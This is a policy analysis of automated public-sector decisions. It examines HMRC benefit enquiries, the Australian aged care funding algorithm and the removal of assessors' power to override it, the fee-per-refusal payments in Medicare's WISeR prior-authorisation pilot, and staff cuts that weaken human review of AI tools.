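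By 27 July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, according to Marks. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. This result is encouraging but early. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8 per cent in December to 41 per cent two months later, because HMRC took longer to decide the cases of people who had not proved their eligibility.

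HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million that the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, it is discussing with the Home Office whether to search a longer period for people who have left the country. It has promised that it won't investigate absences from before a family's claim began, or investigate anyone again for the same suspected absence. But searching a longer period would also pick up more old holidays like Pilbrow's, and families are less likely to have kept their tickets for those.

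## Australian aged care: assessors barred from overruling the algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, Australia's aged care assessors have had no power to change the level of home care funding that an algorithm calculates from their answers, even though they may spend three hours finding out how an older person lives. HMRC's new staff, by contrast, had the power to leave a family's payments alone but little information for deciding when to do so.

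The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire for people applying to Support at Home. This national programme pays for services such as help with showering and dressing, so that older people can stay in their own homes. The health department runs the programme and pays outside organisations to do the assessments. In December 2024 it awarded them A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

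### From questionnaire to funding level

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override*, part of a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, explains how the tool works. An assessor records what the person can do and what help they already have. If needed, the assessor adds one or more of 11 clinically validated tests. The algorithm then works through three layers:

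1. It classifies the person's functional abilities, such as whether they can shower or dress.
2. It takes account of how well their needs are already being met.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

The result is one of eight levels of ongoing funding, a place in a separate programme for people who need only basic help, or no ongoing support. The first two layers follow criteria in the legally binding Aged Care Rules. The third uses regression equations, which give each factor a statistical weight and are not included in the Rules.

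Assessors can also write notes in free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials told a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026 that using them would not be practical, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* The notes help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out how the person could use their funding, but they cannot increase that funding. If an assessor notes that a man with dementia keeps leaving the gas on, the danger can affect his funding level only if one of the fixed questions covers it.

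The order of the algorithm's layers is a particular problem for people with dementia. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate from the official who monitors the aged care system, argues that the first layer gives too much weight to physical ability. Someone who can physically wash may count as independent even if they need supervision to do so safely. The algorithm may have steered them towards a low funding level before it takes their memory into account. The Inspector-General also objects that the algorithm bases the funding level directly on a person's characteristics, without working out which services they need and what those would cost.

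The data behind the algorithm may have had the same weakness. The department built the algorithm on about 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial in 2023, and assessors hardly used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. This is a good reason to check whether the algorithm underestimates dementia, though it does not prove that it does.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* raises the concern that errors compound across the 11 tests, each of which has its own error rate. If every test were wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong result would be 43 per cent for someone who took all 11 and 14 per cent for someone who took three. Many people take only a few of the tests, and a wrong result in one need not change the funding level, so the true effect could be much smaller.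 The article's stronger point is that no study has shown how well the combined assessment predicts the services people turn out to need.

### What the official who signs can change

By law, a person makes the funding decision. This official, called an assessment delegate, signs it after the assessor completes the questionnaire, but must follow the criteria in the Rules. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, told the Senate hearing that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure assessors had filled in the tool as trained. According to Atkinson, the assessors' own decisions are to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

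The table shows what this meant when the new system began.

| What the assessor or delegate wants to do | Allowed from November 2025? |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in the assessment | Yes, if the delegate asks within 42 days of the decision |
| Recommend short-term care, such as end-of-life support, instead of the algorithm's result | Yes, with a recorded reason |
| Recommend residential care instead of ongoing home support | Yes, with a recorded reason |
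| Move someone from level 3 to level 4 because level 3 is too low | No |
| Raise the level because of something in the free-text notes | No |

Under these rules, an assessor who thinks level 3 is too little for someone to live safely at home can recommend residential care, but not level 4. Residential care costs taxpayers around A$123,000 per person a year, compared with about A$30,000 for support at home, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care. The Inspector-General has also heard of people who felt they had to enter residential care because the algorithm allocated them so little support.

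The software still had an override button for the permitted cases. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. An assessor who ignored the ban could therefore cause trouble for an employer that depended on the department for income.

This is misplaced delegation with a human in the loop. The delegate reviews each case and signs the decision, but cannot change a level that follows correctly from the answers. Automation bias plays little part, since many assessors openly disagree with the results. When the department responded to complaints by pointing to the quality of assessors' work, the independent MP Monique Ryan said it had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment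 wrong*. Better training would help assessors fill in the questionnaire, but it would not help a person whose funding is too low even though the answers are correct.

### How the override disappeared

Developers began work on the tool in 2020. In 2022 assessors tried it on actors playing older people and could still override the result. The national trial followed in 2023.

The department then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions, and said it would be prudent to run it this way for a time before letting it determine anyone's funding. The scope of its review did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. At that point the department still intended to use further testing to help decide how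 much responsibility a person should keep.

The government made that choice in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of access to home support, told the Senate hearing that the decision to use an algorithm went through "normal budget" processes and that the government had also decided to remove the override. He did not say who had proposed it.

Assessors learned the details late. In mid-October 2025 officials were still deciding how to explain the policy, and they planned to phone assessment organisations on 31 October, the day before it took effect. They also prepared a reply in case anyone asked how the department could be sure of the algorithm's results once assessors could no longer overrule them. The reply was that the algorithm drew on 22,000 assessments, that assessors used their judgement when filling in the tool, and that the department would monitor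 the results.

Parliament had little chance to object. In *Senate Speech*, delivered in March 2026, Scarr (2026) pointed out that the ban appeared in a user guide, and that the rule the guide cited did not mention overrides. Senator Scarr sits on the committee that examines such rules, and said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would prevent assessors from overruling the result. The department argues that no explicit ban was necessary because the Rules set the criteria for each level, so a delegate who chooses another level breaks them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that assessors had no legal power to replace the result. But a committee reading a list of criteria could easily have missed that the list also removed a human check, much as the British data-sharing board approved HMRC's scheme without knowing that a safeguard had moved.

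Accounts also differ on whether the department tested the algorithm. The website Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at another Senate hearing, the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. The department points to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. Both can be true. The department had tried out the questions and used the answers to adjust the algorithm, but it did this with earlier versions of the tool, under earlier legislation, and while people could still override the result, so it did not test how the final version performs when nobody can correct it.

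### The department's case for consistency

Pugh defended the change by saying that the old system gave people with similar clinical needs very different funding, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. An algorithm gives everyone with the same answers the same level of funding.

Pugh's evidence came from Home Care Packages, the programme that Support at Home replaced. In 2024–25 about 20 to 25 per cent of packages were approved at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent. Differences between assessors probably explain part of this gap. But the figures do not compare people with similar needs, and an area where people are older or seek help later would have more high-level approvals even if every assessor applied the same standard. The department could have tested whether assessors differed by giving the same case files to assessors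 in different places.

Even if assessors were inconsistent, the department could have addressed this without barring them from changing the result. The software already asked for a reason whenever someone used the override, so the department could have compared assessors with one another. If most changed 5 per cent of results and one changed 40 per cent, for example, a supervisor could review that assessor's cases. This would have taken some staff time, but it would also have shown the department where its algorithm was going wrong.

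The ban does not remove all the variation either. About 24 per cent of assessments took place by telephone, so the assessor could not see how the person moved around the house. Assessors also have to interpret what people tell them, and those who learn which answers lead to more funding may be tempted to choose them. An override with a written reason is easier to audit than an answer chosen to increase someone's funding.

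### Was cost the motive?

The department also raised spending in its argument about consistency. Pugh told senators that the old system had given some people more funding than they needed, and cited A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up in Home Care Packages. That total does not show how much assessors over-allocated. Some of the money may have gone to people who did not need it, but people can also leave funding unspent because they are saving it for an emergency or cannot find a provider.

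Other evidence that cost mattered is circumstantial. The government made the decision through the budget, but that is normal for a large spending programme. The department planned to use the trial data for both classification and budget costings, and spending is easier to forecast if assessors cannot change the results. The Inspector-General of Aged Care accepts that the tool was meant to make assessments consistent, but considers that it also serves to ration care and limit federal spending. That judgement about the tool's effect does not prove what ministers intended.

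The override ban has no known savings target, so on this point the evidence of cost pressure is much weaker than in the Robodebt case. The government was also expanding home care, and has committed to 420,000 places by mid-2027, almost three times the number of packages in 2020.

The ban saved little on staff, because the department still pays skilled assessors to visit people and complete long questionnaires. An override would take an assessor a few more minutes, but moving someone up a level costs the government money every year they receive support. An agency can therefore have a financial reason to abolish a check that costs almost nothing to run, especially if assessors would mostly use it to raise funding. Open Forum suggests that the algorithm may give systematically less than experts would, but nobody has published a comparison that could settle this.

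Lower home care funding does not necessarily save money overall. Giving 100 people an extra A$10,000 each a year would cost the government A$1 million. On the Inspector-General's figures, each person who spends the year at home instead of in residential care saves A$93,000, so the extra funding would pay for itself if it kept 11 of the 100 out of residential care. The break-even number is probably higher, because people close to needing residential care cost more than average to support at home. But an official responsible only for the home care budget would see the extra spending and not the saving on residential care.

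The department probably did make the change partly for consistency, since it could point to large differences between jurisdictions. But that does not explain why it allowed no exceptions. The published evidence does not show whether it wanted to control spending or believed that exceptions would bring back the old inequality.

### Why reviews cannot give the error rate

A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to review it. Between November 2025 and the hearing on 1 April 2026, the department registered around 800 requests for internal review of decisions by assessment organisations. It had finalised 181 by the hearing and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13 per cent.

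Aged Care Guide published fuller results some time between mid-April, when the Ombudsman announced an investigation, and 2 July, when the Senate voted on the override.

| Outcome of review | Number | Share of all 541 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed 132 decisions, which was 24 per cent of all those in the table but 59 per cent of the 224 that they either changed or affirmed. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of about 200,000 a year, roughly 100,000 people were assessed with the tool in its first six months, and the number of changed decisions would be about 0.1 per cent of that total.

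None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate. As with Michigan's appeals, people with a good case are more likely to come forward, so 59 per cent is almost certainly too high. But 0.1 per cent would be right only if everyone who did not complain was correctly assessed. The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have given up and others may have solved the problem by getting a new assessment.

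Reviewers may also be unable to correct the results that assessors complain about most. If they have to apply the same criteria, they can change a level that rests on a wrong answer, but not one that follows correctly from a poorly designed rule. Such a case would count as "affirmed" even if every clinician involved thought the funding was too low. To estimate the error rate, the department would have to take a random sample of assessments and ask independent clinicians what support each person needed, without telling them the algorithm's result.

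The industry body Ageing Australia has more than 150 examples of what it considers incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The examples show that assessors and providers are seeing results they think are wrong, but not how common such results are, because people collected the examples for looking wrong.

### What the Ombudsman found

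On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings, which include a failure to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was that people affected by automated decisions should be able to seek review and should get explanations in plain language, and that the business rules and algorithms should be public. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

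The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because experts can easily check regression equations if they have them, but the department had not published enough for outsiders to do so. It released more information on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether the information was detailed enough for independent specialists to recalculate people's results.

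The investigation is strong evidence of poor scrutiny, but it does not show how many people received too little funding, because it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it.

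### An override or an exceptional route?

By then the Senate had voted to restore the override. On 2 July 2026 it passed a bill, sponsored by the opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, that would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. As Aged Care Insite describes the bill, assessors could raise a result but not lower it. This would protect older people from cuts, but it also means that every override would either increase spending or move someone up the queue. The Senate's vote did not change the law by itself, and assessors still had no power to override when the Ombudsman reported in October.

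A separate algorithm sets each person's priority in the queue by deciding how urgently they need support. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place after their assessment. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had assigned him. The rule change in the title concerned how errors in assessments could be corrected, and did not let assessors overrule a result.

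On the day of the Senate vote, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced a different remedy, under which assessment organisations would be able to refer cases to the head of the department if the tool had not captured a person's needs. The government now expects this route, which is for exceptional circumstances, to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

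The new route would restore some human judgement, but someone in the department would decide from a file, and the assessor who had met the person could only make a request. This may produce more consistent decisions than thousands of separate overrides. It also keeps control of spending with the department. The Inspector-General of Aged Care thinks the proposal falls well short of letting clinicians decide. Its value will depend largely on how the department defines "exceptional". If the algorithm regularly underestimates dementia, many people will be affected, and their circumstances will be too common to be exceptional.

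Pressure for a full override has continued. In August the Senate again voted against the automated assessments, according to the Australian Greens press release *Labor humiliation*. In November a parliamentary committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

### The plan for disability budgets

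Australia is preparing a similar system for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after an assessment of their support needs. As in aged care, a person would gather the information and software would calculate the funding.

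The link with savings is more open here. In *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, the disability minister, Mark Butler, said a 2026 law would make the scheme more sustainable and clarify how support determinations work. The disability advocacy group PWDA accuses the government of planning automated decisions "while banking billions of dollars in savings". The government could have made both plans without one causing the other. But if it has already counted the savings, any official who raises a computer-generated budget will be spending money the government has promised to save.

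## US Medicare: reviewers paid from the spending they prevent

Australia stopped letting its aged care assessors overrule an algorithm. In a US Medicare pilot, human reviewers can still overrule one, but the government pays their employers only for the requests the reviewers refuse.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Some choose private plans, known as Medicare Advantage, which often require prior authorisation. A doctor must then get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment, or the insurer may not pay. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required this until January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, then launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in six states. The pilot is due to run through 2031.

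### What needs approval, and who gives it

WISeR covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, spinal fusion in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, some knee surgery, and skin substitutes for severe wounds. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, lists 13 services, while Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) lists 41, apparently because it divides them more finely. About 207,500 of the 6.4 million people in traditional Medicare in the six states had at least one of these treatments in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

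In each state, a single technology company reviews the requests. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the company three days to decide whether a request meets Medicare's existing coverage rules, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. CMS requires a clinician to review a request before the company refuses it, but not before the company approves it. In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health says it approves most online requests in real time, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*. A clinician reviews any request that Cohere's AI flags instead of approving.

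It makes sense to have a clinician review requests before they are refused, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain, while a wrong approval costs Medicare money. But the clinician sees a request only after the software has marked it as doubtful, and the clinician's employer earns nothing by approving it.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and submit a claim to Medicare, which will reject it. The doctor or patient can then appeal. Doctors don't have to ask for approval, but if they don't, the company reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.

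### How a refusal becomes a fee

Michigan and the Netherlands judged fraud detection partly by the money it brought in, but neither is known to have paid its investigators a share. CMS pays the WISeR companies for each refusal that stands, using this formula:

Fee = averted spending × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The example below is for a nerve stimulator. Medicare paid an average of US$17,200 for such services in 2024, according to KFF. The 10 per cent discount is invented.

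| Part of the formula | How CMS sets it | Example | Running total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Averted spending | Average Medicare payment for the service in the state over the previous 12 months, without the patient's share | US$17,200 | US$17,200 |
| Discount | Percentage of claims for the service in the state that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025 | 10% | US$15,480 |
| Payment rate | The same for every service and state | 25% | US$3,870 |
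| Quality multiplier | 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score | 100% | US$3,870 |

The discount exists because Medicare already refused some claims before the pilot, and the companies should not earn money for savings Medicare would have made anyway. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) puts the companies' share at up to 20 per cent, but the official rate is 25 per cent before the other adjustments.

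When a company refuses a request in advance, CMS has to assume the amount of "averted spending". Nobody knows what the doctor would have billed, so CMS uses the average. It also doesn't subtract the cost of any treatment the patient has instead. If a patient who can't get a stimulator has an expensive operation, Medicare may save nothing, but the company still earns its US$3,870.

If the doctor implants the stimulator anyway and the patient wins an appeal against Medicare's rejection of the bill, CMS withholds the company's US$3,870 fee, or takes it back if it has already paid. The company also loses the fee if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval. In both cases the company earns nothing, just as if it had approved the request at the start, but it must also pay for the extra reviews.

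The clawback therefore makes a wrongful refusal unprofitable only if someone overturns it. Suppose refusing a request costs the company US$150 more than approving it, because of the clinician's time and later resubmissions. A refusal that stands earns US$3,870 before that extra cost, so refusing is profitable on average if the chance of the refusal standing is above about 4 per cent. Even if doctors and patients overturned nine out of ten refusals, the company would gain an average of US$237 per refusal.

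If Medicare pays US$500 for a service, the fee for refusing it is US$112.50 on the same assumptions, and the company loses money on every refusal. Companies therefore have the most reason to refuse expensive treatments and may have no reason to refuse cheap ones. An auditor could look for the effect of the fee by comparing how often a company wrongly refuses expensive and cheap treatments.

### How far the safeguards reach

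CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against wrongful refusals. A company can earn only one fee however many times a doctor resubmits a request, and it pays for each new review itself, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time if it expects the doctor to resubmit. Companies must also exempt doctors who have at least 10 requests in an assessment period and get 90 per cent of them approved. They may lower the approval threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026), a notice from the Washington contractor, sets it at 80 per cent. The exemption benefits the company as well as the doctors, because it saves the cost of reviewing requests that the company would nearly always approve.

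Appeals go to someone with no share in the savings. In Texas, the company that normally processes Medicare claims hears them, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR’s Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*. Medicare pays these companies the cost of their reviews, whatever the outcome.

The quality multiplier, which reflects how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are, is much weaker. The worst possible score reduces the stimulator fee by only US$387, to US$3,483, and a company could make up for that by issuing about 11 per cent more refusals that stand. CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. These threats are more serious because they put all of the company's income at risk, but CMS has to discover the bad decisions first.

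Patients also cannot appeal an advance refusal. They can appeal only a rejected bill, so they must first have the treatment with no assurance that Medicare will pay for it. Few doctors are likely to implant a US$17,200 device without that assurance. A patient who goes without the treatment has no bill to appeal, and the company keeps its fee unless the doctor resubmits the request successfully.

Private Medicare Advantage plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to an earlier article that Terzo cites. Nine in ten of those refusals went unchallenged, although four in five appeals succeeded. At those rates, appeals under WISeR would reverse 8 of every 100 refusals. Resubmissions would cancel some of the fees for the other 92, but nobody has published how many.

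CMS treats a request made after the 120-day limit as a new one, so a later approval does not appear to cancel the company's fee for the earlier refusal. Medicare would then pay for both the treatment and the earlier refusal. A second refusal after 120 days could apparently earn the company a second fee.

### What the lawsuit revealed

Much of what the public knows about the pilot's first months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF asked CMS for records in January 2026, received none and sued in March. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) announced the release of about 1,000 pages in September, and EFF published more in October.

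According to the records, CMS rushed the launch, starting the pilot six months after announcing it despite warnings from doctors and one of its contractors. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Because CMS would not delay, Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every prior authorisation request until the software was ready, without anyone judging whether the treatment was necessary.

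CMS noticed many of the problems. Between January and March it sent formal warnings or demands for information to four of the six contractors (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). The table also shows the publicly available approval rates for those months.

| State | Contractor | What CMS raised with the contractor | Approval rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
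| Arizona | Zyter | 27 February: no decision letters sent to doctors or patients | None |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 6 February: 459 cases awaiting a letter, some for 23 days | None |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | 20 February: online portal still not working after an extension | None; planned to approve everything at first |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter released | None |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter released | 62% at first, 84% after physician review |
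| Washington | Virtix Health | 17 March: blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | Under 50%, January to March |

Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said they had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if the company missed the deadlines for a corrective plan. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required a corrective plan from Virtix too, for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions.

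Some patients waited much longer than 72 hours. EFF found that one request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for treatments that patients had once received within about two weeks. In Oklahoma, Tahir interviewed Bill Curry, a cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. In February, Curry learned on arrival that he now needed approval, so he had to go home and return about a month later.

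The short timetable, for which CMS was responsible, and the unfinished software are better explanations for these delays than the fee. A company earns nothing from a request it has not answered, and slow decisions lower its quality score.

CMS told members of Congress that the companies were deciding requests within about three days. The members replied in a June letter, published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), that this figure seemed to leave out the time doctors then wait for a tracking number, which has to appear on the bill. One Ohio practice reported waiting more than six weeks for a number.

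### How many requests the companies refused

Accounts of the same records give different numbers of refusals. EFF says that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo gives 5,944 for two companies over the same period. Neither explains the difference, so neither total is a safe basis for a national estimate. EFF also found that Virtix had refused more requests than it approved.

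The Texas rates come from the *Washington Post*, as reported in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Private plans often approve more than 90 per cent of requests, but they review many ordinary treatments. CMS chose the WISeR treatments because it thought doctors were overusing them, so a lower approval rate would be reasonable if CMS was right.

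The change from 62 to 84 per cent is more informative. Of every 100 requests, 38 did not pass at first, and physicians then approved 22 of those, or 58 per cent. If the AI had only flagged the 38 requests for attention, physicians were not simply deferring to it, since they cleared more than half. But if the company had already refused the requests, a clinician should have reviewed each one before the refusal. In that case, so many reversals would suggest that the first reviews were careless or that doctors had left out documents. The published figures do not show which happened.

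No published record shows how long clinicians spend on each refusal or how often they disagree with the AI. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether clinicians really review the refusals, as required. The members of Congress asked CMS for other information, including approval rates by state, successful appeals, and how many refusals the companies reversed after a discussion between clinicians. They did not ask for either of these figures, although the companies' software could probably record both easily.

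### Fewer treatments, but which ones?

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used Epic Cosmos, a database with more than 300 million patient records, to count how often traditional Medicare patients in the six states received the targeted treatments each month, from two years before the launch to six months after it. They compared this with the rest of the country.

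The comparison matters because use of a treatment can rise or fall everywhere for reasons unrelated to WISeR. Neprash and Barnett also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. If use of those services had fallen just as much in the pilot states, the cause would probably have been something other than prior authorisation. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes from the study.

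| Services | Raw change in pilot states | Raw change elsewhere | Study's estimate of the effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −15% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | About −20% |
| Planned for WISeR but not included | −2% | +5% | No significant change |

If the pilot states had followed the national trend, they would have had 114 injections for every 100 before the pilot. They had 93, a gap of about 18 per cent, which is close to the 15 per cent that the study estimated from its monthly comparison. The same calculation for the services CMS left out gives a gap of about 7 per cent. The second gap may be due to chance, but it means something other than WISeR could have caused part of the fall in the targeted services.

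This is good evidence that the pilot reduced treatment, but not that it reduced waste. If doctors gave 850 injections when they would otherwise have given 1,000, the count would be the same whether the missing 150 were useless or were the only thing that let some patients walk. Neprash called this "the key question we can't yet answer".

The study also does not show why fewer treatments were given. The companies may have refused some requests, doctors may have stopped asking because of the paperwork or switched patients to something else, and some patients may still have been waiting. The effect on injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, which would be expected if backlogs cleared or doctors learned which documents to send. The effect on the other services shrank much less, from 21 to 18 per cent.

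The difference matters for the fee because a company earns money when it refuses a request, but not when a doctor decides not to make one. If most of the fall came from doctors not making requests, Medicare got those savings without paying for them, and any harm came from the paperwork rather than the profit motive. Ohio might help to separate the two explanations. If Innovaccer did approve everything for a time, a fall in treatment there then could not have come from refusals on medical grounds.

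Showing whether the missing treatments were wasteful would take a different kind of study. Independent clinicians could judge a random sample of refused and abandoned cases, much as they could test Australia's aged care algorithm. Researchers could also follow the patients to see whether they ended up in more pain or in hospital. Barnett also suggested that doctors might adapt until the pilot barely changes who gets care and mostly adds work.

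### The case for checking, and the fight in Congress

The government has good reason to look for waste, which makes up about 25 per cent of US health spending according to an estimate cited by CMS. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more, and the WISeR formula can be seen as balancing that incentive with an opposite one. Patients gain nothing from an operation that does not work, and advance approval gives doctors more certainty than treating first and risking a rejected bill.

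Skin substitutes are the most striking example. Medicare spending on them rose from about US$510 million in 2019 to US$10.3 billion in 2024, when they made up 83 per cent of all spending on WISeR services. Government inspectors reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. But KFF found that most of the growth came from prices, which rose by 820 per cent while use rose by 84 per cent, and prior authorisation does not lower prices. On the day the pilot began, CMS also introduced a fixed national rate for most skin substitutes of US$127.28 per square centimetre, down from an average of US$1,470. CMS expected this to cut spending on them by nearly 90 per cent. The new rate addresses most of the problem without requiring anyone to refuse patients treatment.

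That leaves a weaker financial case for the rest of the pilot. Most of the patients it affects want treatment for pain, and national spending on the other WISeR services rose by only 6.6 per cent in five years, more slowly than Medicare spending on outpatient and doctors' services as a whole. Some of those treatments may still be unnecessary, but there was no sudden rise in spending on them that required a launch before the software was ready.

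Unlike in Australian aged care, saving money is an openly stated aim here, and the contractors' pay depends partly on it. The case that cost pressure weakened scrutiny is still incomplete, because no published evidence shows that the contractors refused more requests than they would have for a flat fee. CMS could test this by giving a sample of the contractors' cases to reviewers whose pay does not depend on their decisions.

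Congress had little say before the pilot began. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to lawmakers. GAO also said the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies. The decision that the notice was a rule let Democrats seek a vote on repealing it. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up their resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

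Some Republicans as well as Democrats oppose the pilot. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted to ban funding for it in September 2025 and again in June 2026, but Congress left the first ban out of the final law, and the second bill stalled. The current temporary government funding law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to add a ban before Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

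CMS may add more states and services. An internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as candidates for later years. Patients who need some of these services could not safely wait the two days that CMS allows for an urgent decision.

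## US and New Zealand job cuts: fewer people left to review

Medicare's contractors still need a clinician to look at a request before they refuse it. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an official at the US Department of Agriculture, told a technology conference that keeping a human in the loop in this way was "untenable" for the federal government's AI tools because "we just don't have the resources anymore". According to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Rojas blamed cutbacks that had left the department short of resources and contractors.

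Rojas manages IT programmes and security, and was speaking about AI tools in general rather than farm payments or food benefits. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He supported keeping humans in the loop and said that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences.

In most of the earlier cases, an agency adopted software partly to save money on staff. Rojas described the reverse, in which an agency loses staff first and then turns to software because too few people are left. That account combines three claims: the agency cut staff, AI took over their tasks, and checking got worse. The first can be true without the others, since an agency that loses staff may instead leave work undone or make the remaining employees work longer hours.

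### What would replace the reviewer

Rojas wanted limits on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Each would have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and could reach only the data and systems it needed. An agency would let agents work without a person only if it had a good framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and had a "demilitarised zone", a buffer between its internal network and the outside world. It would also monitor its networks and tools continuously.

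These are sensible security measures, but they would not catch an ordinary wrong decision. Suppose an agent has permission to read a farmer's application and draft a reply. It could misread the farm's size and refuse the payment without exceeding its permissions, and the network logs would look normal. Someone would have to compare the reply with the application to find the mistake. An agency with few staff could still do this for a random sample of replies.

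### A million hours at the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies. It lost nearly 40 per cent of its staff after October 2024, according to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. In April 2026 its deputy head, Michael Lynch, described a plan to save a million hours of work. In Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026), he said the aim was to "not replace people" but to move them to more valuable work, which would help with the agency's "workforce challenges". He also said that having fewer staff had not slowed GSA down.

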